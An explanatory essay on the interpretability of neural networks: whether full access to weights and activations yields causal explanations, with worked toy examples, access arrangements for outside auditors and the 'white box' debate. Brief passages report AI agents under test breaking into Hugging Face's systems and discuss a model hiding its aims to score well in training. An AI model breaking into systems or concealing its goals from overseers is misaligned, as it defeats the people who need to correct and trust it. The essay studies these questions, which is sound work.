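# Whether neural networks are fully observable and whether their behaviour can be given a causal description

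## What is there to observe inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, each of which takes in some numbers, combines them and passes one number on. Such networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write text. Developers design the process that trains a network rather than writing its inner workings by hand, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Yet the finished network runs on an ordinary computer, and whoever controls the computer can print every number in it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks, disagree about how much follows from that. A network might be fully observable, meaning that someone can read every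 value that determines its output, and still lack a causal description. A causal description is a simpler account, with fewer variables, that predicts what the network does and what happens when somebody changes a value inside it.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A unit's activation is the value it produces for a particular input, so it varies with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output.

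A language model generates text one token at a time, with one forward pass for each. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and software cuts the input text into them before the first pass. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. The network takes a window of the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number c, and returns a score for each token in its dictionary. A separate rule then picks the next token. It may take the token with the highest score or draw one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. If the dictionary had just three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The chosen token joins the end of the window, the oldest token drops out if the window is full, and the network runs again with the same weights. The loop stops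 when the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer layer typically has two parts: an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which consists of units like the ones above. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the places where a researcher can look. The activations of each part are also lists of numbers.

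### A network with six weights

A very small network has all of these ingredients. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units (hidden because they lie between input and output) and one output:

- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y = H1 + H2

The weights into H1 are 1 and −1, those into H2 are −1 and 1, and both weights into Y are 1. On the input (5, 2), H1 computes ReLU(3) = 3 and H2 computes ReLU(−3) = 0, so the output is 3. On (2, 5), the hidden values are (0, 3) and the output is again 3. On (4, 4), both hidden values and the output are 0.

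If we run the network on (5, 2) again but set H1 to 1 by hand before computing Y, the hidden values are (1, 0) and the output is 1.

This network has two true descriptions, at different levels. The first is a list of the six weights and the rule that each unit applies. The second is that the network computes the absolute difference of its inputs. If somebody doubles the two weights into H1 and halves the weight out of it, the list changes, but the second description still holds because the output is unchanged on every input. On the input (5, 2), for example, H1 becomes 6 and the output remains 3. However, the second description can't be used to predict the output of 1 in the run where H1 was set by hand, because it has no term that corresponds to H1. To cover that case too, a description would need a variable something like "the amount by which x1 exceeds x2".

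Training can also produce this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden units to output the absolute values of three numbers. For each input x, the trained network had one unit that computed ReLU(x) and another that computed ReLU(−x), and the output added the two. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the pair H1 and H2 in a slightly larger example. They add a third unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), and halve the sum of all three, which gives the larger of two positive numbers. For (5, 2), the result is (3 + 0 + 7) / 2 = 5.

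### The network as a causal model

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. Geiger and colleagues set out a version without probabilities for use on neural networks. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while everything else is held constant. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl's notation for the run above is do(H1 = 1).

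A neural network already has this form. In the small example, the variables are x1, x2, H1, H2 and Y, and the three equations are the mechanisms for H1, H2 and Y. The program that runs the network contains the arrows, so nobody has to infer them from data, as an economist would. Mueller and colleagues point out that, for a network of any size, we can treat the computational graph, the diagram of which value feeds into which, as the full causal graph from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. They also give the usual measure of how much a single value matters, its indirect effect. This is the difference between some measurement of the output on a normal run and the same measurement after an intervention on that value. If we replace H1 with 1 on the input (5, 2), its indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2.

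So there is always at least one causal account of a network, namely its own arithmetic. It is complete, and it is as long as the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the low-level causal model and contrasts it with the high-level models that researchers propose, which are hypotheses about the algorithm that the network carries out. (Causal abstraction is the relation that has to hold between the two if the hypothesis is right.)

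### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test such hypotheses by intervening. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a procedure in which they compute the components in their normal order up to the one of interest, replace its value with a chosen one, and compute the rest using that value. The techniques differ mainly in where the replacement value comes from. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero or an average over many inputs. Activation patching uses the value that the component took on another input.

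Suppose that a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher can run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, save one layer's activations, and insert them into the run on the Colosseum sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations were enough to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, and it calls inserting activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run noising. It warns that the two are different tests, since denoising shows whether a component is enough to restore a behaviour and noising shows whether the behaviour needs it. In the small network, take (5, 2) as the normal input and (2, 2), where the output is 0, as the altered one. Inserting H1 = 3 into the run on (2, 2) raises the output to 3, and inserting H1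 = 0 into the run on (5, 2) lowers it to 0, so H1 passes both tests. H2 passes neither because it is zero on both inputs, although the network needs it on (2, 5). The result of a patch therefore depends on which pair of inputs is used, so the same guide recommends trying a range of pairs.

One can also change a value on a single connection. Setting x1 to 0 everywhere it is used in the run on (5, 2) gives hidden values of (0, 2) and an output of 2. Setting it to 0 only where it enters H2 leaves H1 at 3, makes H2 equal to 2, and gives an output of 5.

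All these techniques risk putting a network into a state that no input would produce. In the small network, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so at least one hidden unit is always at zero. Inserting H2 = 4 from a run on (2, 6) into the run on (5, 2) changes the hidden state to (3, 4) and the output to 7. Both hidden values occur in normal runs, but never together, so it is doubtful whether the 7 reveals anything about how the network treats real inputs. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of other models, gives this warning about patching in general and especially about zero ablation, because the inserted value does not come from any input.

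### Features, circuits and superposition

Large networks have too many units to discuss one by one, so researchers mostly talk about features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. For instance, if x1 is always larger than x2, H1 and its three connections form a circuit that produces the small network's output.

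Researchers often use the term "feature", but its definition is not fully settled. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a word for them. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and do not firmly commit to any.

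A single unit often responds to more than one feature, and is then called polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Features frequently correspond to directions rather than to single units. The activations of a layer with n units are n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the point lies along that feature's direction. A direction may involve many units.

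A network can also have more features than units, which is called superposition. The arithmetic of the small network shows how this works. Suppose a network must store two non-negative features, x1 and x2, in a single number, and it stores x1 − x2. The units H1 and H2 can then recover the features from that number. When only one feature is present, both values are correct, so (5, 0) comes back as (5, 0) and (0, 2) as (0, 2). But (5, 2) comes back as (3, 0), and both values are wrong. The scheme works well when the two features rarely occur together, because errors are then rare.

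Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn such schemes on their own during training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. With 20 features and five dimensions, the first extra features appeared in opposed pairs, as in the example just given, and other geometric patterns followed as sparsity increased. They also trained networks of 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. At two units per input, 40 units would cover only 20 inputs. Once the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks represented more features than they had units and computed a useful approximation. These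 were small networks trained on artificial data, and the paper leaves open how far the results apply to real networks. If they do apply, the weights of real networks will be harder to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal of reading a network like a computer program. It treats the weights as the natural parts to read, because they hold in every context, and names superposition as a main obstacle to reading them directly.

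### Two senses of "observable"

The word "observable" has an older meaning in control theory, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 for systems whose internal state an engineer cannot inspect. Such a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. For example, the state of a cart moving at constant speed consists of its position and speed. A sensor that reports the position every second makes the cart observable, because two readings give the speed. A sensor that reports only the speed does not, because its readings would be the same wherever the cart started. Suppose a linear system has n state variables, its state changes by s(t+1) = A·s(t), and its sensor reports C·s(t). The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the cart, the rank is 2 with the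 first sensor and 1 with the second.

Researchers have applied this notion to language models, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the two fields have drawn on each other. Liu and colleagues asked whether different internal histories of a language model could produce the same text. They found that this cannot happen if the model picks tokens without randomness and the user can see the whole prompt. The state that the model carries from one step to the next is the window of tokens, and each token it produces goes into that window, so a reader of the text can see that state. But if the company that runs the model puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, ahead of the user's words, several internal histories may lie behind the same text.

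All of this applies to an outsider who sees only the output. Even the network of six weights is not fully observable to them, because an output of 3 could come from the hidden values (3, 0) or (0, 3). Someone with full access to the network can simply print H1 and H2, just as the company can look up its own system prompt. In this second sense, a network is fully observable if every value that determines its output can be read, even if the output alone reveals little about them.

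Real networks, the largest of which have up to trillions of weights, raise two questions. The first is whether a person with full access can read everything that determines what the network does. Some researchers hold that they can, and that nothing about its behaviour therefore needs to stay hidden. The second is whether that person can turn what they have read into a causal description. For a unit whose weights are 1 and −1, "the amount by which x1 exceeds x2" is such a description.

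## Can everything that determines a network's behaviour be observed?

Several interpretability researchers answer yes, at least for a person with full access, who can read and set every weight and activation and rerun the network at will. They then draw a larger conclusion. None of them sets the reasoning out in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A network's weights, its input and the rules of its arithmetic together determine its output.
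2. A person with full access can read all of these exactly, along with every activation that the network computes on the way.
3. The same person can set any of these values by hand and rerun the network as often as they like, and so can find out by experiment what each value does.
4. If someone can read, set and replay everything that determines a behaviour, nothing about that behaviour need stay hidden from them.
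5. Therefore nothing about a network's behaviour need stay hidden from a person with full access.

### Three statements of the argument

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, whose company Goodfire builds interpretability tools, makes the claim in the boldest terms. Ho writes that researchers already have complete access to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns (the numbers that set how much each position in a text draws on every other), so whatever happens inside is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Biologists have made great progress despite imperfect measurements and indirect observation. Ho expects networks to be easier to study, because researchers can probe any layer and run as many controlled interventions as their computing power allows. But he says that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour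 people will ever be able to explain. He is sure of premises 1 to 3 but only hopeful about premise 4.

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists the advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains. Neuroscientists get noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons, and they lose access to those neurons when the animal dies or the probe comes out. Olah can record every unit of an artificial network on millions of inputs, without noise, and return the next day to find the units unchanged. Neuroscientists are still mapping which neurons connect to which, and even a finished map would not show how strong the connections are, whereas a network's weights show both. Researchers can also silence units or edit connections. Olah cites a team that removed certain features from a game-playing network, which then stopped detecting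 one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Because everyone can load the same network, researchers can also build on each other's findings. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know one unit in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector. He concludes that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to reason their way through a network, though he admits that this is tricky.

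The AI researcher Quintin Pope used a thought experiment about AIs to show how hard it is to observe a brain. An alien gives researchers a collection of AIs, some about as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. Each one is unique, runs all the time and cannot be copied, paused or restarted. To see inside, a researcher has to open the hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, each much wider than the circuits it touches, using only the technology of the 1960s. James Olds and Peter Milner worked under roughly these conditions in 1953, when they found that an electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, although most people would expect such conditions to allow little progress in a few decades.

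Pope is optimistic about this, because evolution made no effort to keep brains easy to study, and engineers who do make that effort should be able to build something better. However, his example also counts against the argument from full access. He infers from it that brains must be much easier to interpret than current networks. If people with ten blunt electrodes did well on brains, and people with perfect access have found networks hard, then access was never the main obstacle. The success with brains was also modest. Olds and Milner found where a current has a certain effect, which falls far short of explaining how the brain works out what is rewarding.

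Premise 4 takes the argument from reading a network to explaining it, and those who call networks "white boxes" disagree about it with those who object to the name. Premises 1 to 3 are more concrete claims about computers, and there is a fair amount of evidence on how well they hold. Where they fail, it matters whether observation is impossible in principle, requires too many resources, or is not permitted.

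### Runs that do not repeat

In theory, a forward pass is a function, so the same weights and input always give the same output. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because the software usually draws each token at random. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and his colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with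 "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1010.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the changes in order to other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see. When the team rewrote the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, because the order varies from run to run if processor cores each add their share to a total as they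 finish. The lab found that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no step of this kind, and that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time it multiplies the same two matrices.

This fix makes the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent after LMSYS built the same idea into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

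Premise 1 therefore holds if the "rules of its arithmetic" include the order of the additions. No diagram of the network shows that order, and it may depend on other users' requests. The operator can record it or fix it in advance, so this is a practical limit. It matters most when a model has done something alarming on a busy server and the operator has kept only the prompt and the weights. A rerun may produce a different token at some point, and every later token then follows from a different text. Rounding errors are tiny, so this should happen mainly where two tokens have almost equal scores, as "Queens" and "New" presumably did.

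### How many numbers one run produces

Meta has published the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model whose weights anyone can download. It has 126 layers. For each token, every layer outputs 16,384 numbers, and its multi-layer perceptron has 53,248 hidden units. Each layer also has 128 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism. For each token, every head computes one number for that token and one for each earlier token. The model can take about 131,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long novel. The activations for a text of that length, at two bytes per number, are roughly as follows.

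| Values | Calculation | Count | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs | 126 × 16,384 × 131,072 | 271 billion | 0.5 terabytes |
| Hidden units | 126 × 53,248 × 131,072 | 879 billion | 1.8 terabytes |
| Attention patterns | 126 × 128 × 131,072² ÷ 2 | 139 trillion | 277 terabytes |

The 405 billion weights take up about 0.8 terabytes, so the full record of one run is several hundred times as large as the network. A person reading one number per second would need about 8,600 years to read the layer outputs alone. One of the advantages on Olah's list also looks smaller at this scale. He pointed out that researchers could study each unit in the early layers of InceptionV1 individually, because those layers contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the corresponding area of the human brain. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million hidden units in its multi-layer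 perceptrons.

Nobody has to store all of this, though. The text fits into about half a megabyte, and anyone who has the text and the weights can recompute any activation, as long as the run is repeatable. Premise 2 therefore holds for every single value. In practice, looking at all the values is limited mostly by human attention, since computers can fetch the numbers far faster than people can think about them.

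The same problem arises with records that are much easier to read than activations. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that software allows to take actions, such as running code) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

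### Who may look inside a closed model

Anyone with enough hardware can have full access to Llama or Qwen. The companies that make the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, but this only restricts who has permission to look, since their own staff can read everything.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would respond to a small change in each value), and lets the auditor retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the network, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. When the paper appeared, outside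 audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Grey-box access differs from full access in more than degree, because even one unrecorded unit can leave a mechanism undetermined.

The paper also describes an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights. This would satisfy premises 2 and 3 almost completely, so a company can protect its weights from theft and still let others study them.

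By late 2026, outsiders could see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started to receive access like that of an employee. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

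The architecture is the most important item on that list for the argument from full access, because it supplies the rules of the arithmetic in premise 1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone who had the program but knew nothing about the machine would have little more than a long list of numbers. METR can learn a lot about what Anthropic's models do and how the company handles them without the architecture, but its access falls short of what premises 1 to 3 describe.

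OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations with fairly narrow tasks: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with access to intermediate versions of the model. Only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing what happens inside the models. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

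Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not keep this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, similarly objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics seem right about the promise, but most of what they find missing is information about the company and its staff, which reading a network's activations would not provide.

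Outsiders also need access to the right version of the weights. Training changes the weights continually, and developers save copies called checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An auditor could therefore read every weight of a released model without seeing the version that caused the problem.

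### The network and the system around it

Premise 1 is about a network, but people mostly encounter networks as parts of larger systems. Besides the network, a deployed assistant includes the rule that picks tokens, a system prompt, stored text from earlier conversations, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser. It may exchange messages with other agents, and it responds to a user. All of these help determine what the assistant does, and the limits on observing them differ.

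The random choice of tokens is the easiest to deal with. Computers normally generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat them. According to LMSYS, the SGLang software lets users set a seed for each request, so text that looks random can be reproduced exactly.

System prompts, stored text and filters are files and programs on the operator's computers. The operator can read them, and anyone else could with permission. People without that access can mistake the cause of a behaviour. For example, an assistant's refusal to answer a question may come from the network or from a filter that blocked the question before it reached the network. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access cannot study the network and the filter separately.

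A researcher can observe how a network responds to an intervention, but not how the user would have responded to the changed output. Suppose a travel assistant recommends Rome and the customer asks for flights there. A researcher can set an activation by hand so that the assistant recommends Paris, and can read the new answer exactly, but cannot find out what the customer would have typed next. The log contains only the message the customer sent, and nobody can reset a person to an earlier state and run the conversation again. This is a limit in principle, at least for anyone who has access only to the computer. A second language model could play the customer, but the experiment would then be about a different system.

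Websites and other outside tools are only partly open to replay. The owner of a website might be able to restore its earlier state and send it a different request, but the researcher usually can't. A company can avoid this problem by testing an agent in a closed environment where it controls every tool and can replay the whole system, though the results may not carry over fully to the open internet.

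Other agents on the same computers are also networks, so someone with full access can record and rerun them too. The difficulty is again the resources this takes, because each agent's input depends on what the others have written. Mother Jones reports that, after the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt acknowledged he knew of no good approaches for understanding what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many of them work together. Some risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Apollo Research's examples are whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond when it flags something.

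### What the weights do not record

Training produces the weights, but nobody can recover the training history from them, even in principle. Suppose the six-weight network that computes the absolute difference of two numbers is trained further on the input (7, 3), with the correct answer 4. The network already outputs 4, so its error is zero. The usual training methods change the weights in proportion to the error, so here they change nothing. The final weights are the same whether or not the training data included this example, so examining them can't show whether it did. A person could also have typed in the same six numbers by hand.

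It doesn't contradict premise 1, however. Once the weights are fixed, the network's history can affect its next output only through them, so a researcher who wants to know what the network will do on a given input can ignore that history. The history matters for other questions, such as why a model flatters its users or which examples a developer should remove before training the next one.

Researchers can answer those questions from the developer's records, if the developer kept them and is willing to share them. Ai2 is a research institute that publishes its training data and methods along with its models. In September 2026 it reported that researchers at Goodfire had used this material to study a stage of training that uses examples of better and worse answers. They traced unwanted behaviour in the resulting model back to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes.

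## Why is a complete record of the computation not yet an explanation?

Premise 4 of the argument from full access holds that someone who can read, set and replay everything behind a behaviour could discover everything about it. In 2023 a public dispute began over a similar claim, that neural networks should be called "white boxes".

### The "white box" dispute

Nora Belrose (2023), an interpretability researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that networks are white boxes because "we have full read-write access to their internals". Brains are black boxes in her terms because nobody can observe most of what happens inside them. A network is a computer program, and she wrote that people can analyse and manipulate programs however they want at essentially no cost. She and Quintin Pope made the same claim later that year in "AI is easy to control".

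Her main example is gradient descent, the standard training method. The software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Suppose a developer wants the six-weight network to output 4 instead of 3 on the input (5, 2). With squared error and a step size of 0.01, one step changes the weights into H1 from 1 and −1 to 1.10 and −0.96, and the weight out of H1 from 1 to 1.06. The output rises to about 3.79. The developer did not have to know that the network computed an absolute difference, and the calculation does not show that it no longer does. The output on (4, 4) has risen from 0 to about 0.59, but the developer will find this out only by trying that input or one like it.

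Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, proposes replacing the two disputed terms with two statements that he hopes all sides can accept. First, he agrees with Belrose that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, and that nobody can do this even to a mouse. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying, intuitive way why it didn't say "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, and programmers can often explain an oddity in an ordinary program within minutes. Byrnes admits that networks are not unique in this respect, since some drugs work although nobody has found out how, despite great efforts.

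In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Kaj Sotala guessed that researchers would need less than ten years, rather than decades, to develop a fairly rigorous theory for such questions, as long as developers did not keep switching to designs that work in entirely different ways.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, also replied to the joint essay. He considered having the weights a reason for hope. He thought people could probably work out what goes on inside networks, and that they had large advantages over neuroscientists. But he thought the gap between having the weights and understanding them was huge, and that research was closing it slowly. He also expected that whatever people learned would help them build more capable systems before it helped them build safe ones.

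Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. The "white box" point, he said, was that a method with access to the weights controls a system better than one without it, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works inside. The point had almost nothing to do with reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms. Belrose also based her case on optimisation that uses access to the weights.

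This defence drops the claim that premise 4 depends on. If a developer can steer a network without knowing how it works, steering it successfully is no evidence that anyone can explain it. The two sides still disagree about whether steering is enough for safety. Belrose argued that gradient descent would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to improve the network's score in training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replies that an AI with a hidden aim could score well precisely because it knew it had to, and training would then improve its skill at scoring and leave the aim unchanged. Neither essay reports an experiment on this. Settling it by inspection would require recognising a plan among the activations, which takes the kind of understanding that Pope said his argument did not need.

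### Three senses of "understand"

The question is difficult partly because "understanding" a network can mean at least three things. A person may be able to simulate the network, getting its output by carrying out every step. They may be able to predict its output with less work than running it would take. Or they may be able to explain it to another person, in terms the listener knows or can learn, so that the listener sees why the network produced this output and what would have changed it.

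For the six-weight network, the description "it computes the absolute difference" serves all three purposes on normal runs, though it saves only a few steps of arithmetic. In larger systems, a description can serve one purpose without serving all three. Engineers often train a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, which reduces the computation needed for prediction, but the small network may be just as hard to explain. Conversely, a meteorologist can explain why thunderstorms tend to form on hot afternoons and still need a supercomputer to forecast next week's weather.

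Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding closely to compression. On their view, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter account from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that a zip file is shorter than the original document, but reading it wouldn't obviously teach anyone more. So an explanation must be a compression that helps somebody understand, and which compressions do that depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may be content with a loose account, while someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a more precise one.

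Full access to a network guarantees only that researchers can simulate it. Premise 4 is true, apart from the practical limits on replay, if "hidden" means "impossible to compute", but it needs a further argument if "hidden" means "impossible to explain". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a strange paradox that researchers know everything about a network's arithmetic, to any precision, and still don't understand the system. Physicists usually begin with observations and look for the mathematics behind them, whereas interpretability researchers begin with the mathematics and have to run experiments to find out what it does.

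### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording explored the difference between a complete record and an explanation, using a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I computer and early Atari game consoles. It has about 3,500 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording recorded the state of every transistor while the simulated chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

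They then treated the recordings as if they came from a brain. They analysed the wiring diagram, looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture, measured which transistors switched together, and averaged the activity over regions of the chip. They also used statistical methods to look for the direction of influence between regions and to reduce the many signals to a few underlying patterns.

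In the lesion experiments, which imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still ran. A little under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and about as many stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but no transistor on the chip is specific to a game. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which one game may happen to depend on where the others do not. A neuroscientist who interpreted this result like a brain lesion study might wrongly conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". The finding would also be unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

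Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods revealed real patterns but not how the chip is organised. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out a program's instructions. Since the recordings were complete, more data of the same kind would not have helped.

Disabling a transistor is the same kind of operation as ablating a unit in a network, and it can mislead in the same way the patching test on H2 did in the six-weight network. The chip study counts against particular methods, but it does not show that complete records are useless. Engineers explain the 6502 in textbooks. They have an advantage over interpretability researchers because other engineers designed the chip in layers that people could follow, whereas nobody designed the inside of a trained network.

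### Is there anything short to say?

Kording later raised the more basic doubt that a trained network may have no short explanation for even better methods to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the observation that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They and their students understand that code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although these are "fully observed", nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

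Lillicrap and Kording think that an account must be compact to count as understanding, at least for people as they are now, and they illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. The number of possible games of Go has more than 10⁴⁸ digits. A rough count of only the plausible games gives about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a maxim that rules out half of them barely helps. People have long tried to condense good play into books, largely without success, and Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that plays well to be about as complicated as the game.

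Their explanation is that most of what a capable network contains comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network that uses them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such things about each. Attempts to shrink networks also supported this explanation in 2019. Engineers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the reduced versions.

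Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain the way physics describes a gas, by properties like temperature and pressure instead of the positions of its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects that go back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network also differ in ways that matter, so the doubt seems to apply there too.

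They recommend that researchers concentrate on what they can state briefly: the network's architecture, its training objective and the rule that updates its weights. This knowledge lets an engineer build a similar system for a new task, and it can also help explain particular answers. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the way to explain "apple" might be to find the training examples that pushed the model towards it and ask where they came from. But a learning rule cannot by itself explain why a model does one thing rather than another, because the same rule would have produced the opposite behaviour from different data. The rule describes how the weights were produced, but a person who wants to predict the effect of setting H1 to 1 needs to know what H1 does now.

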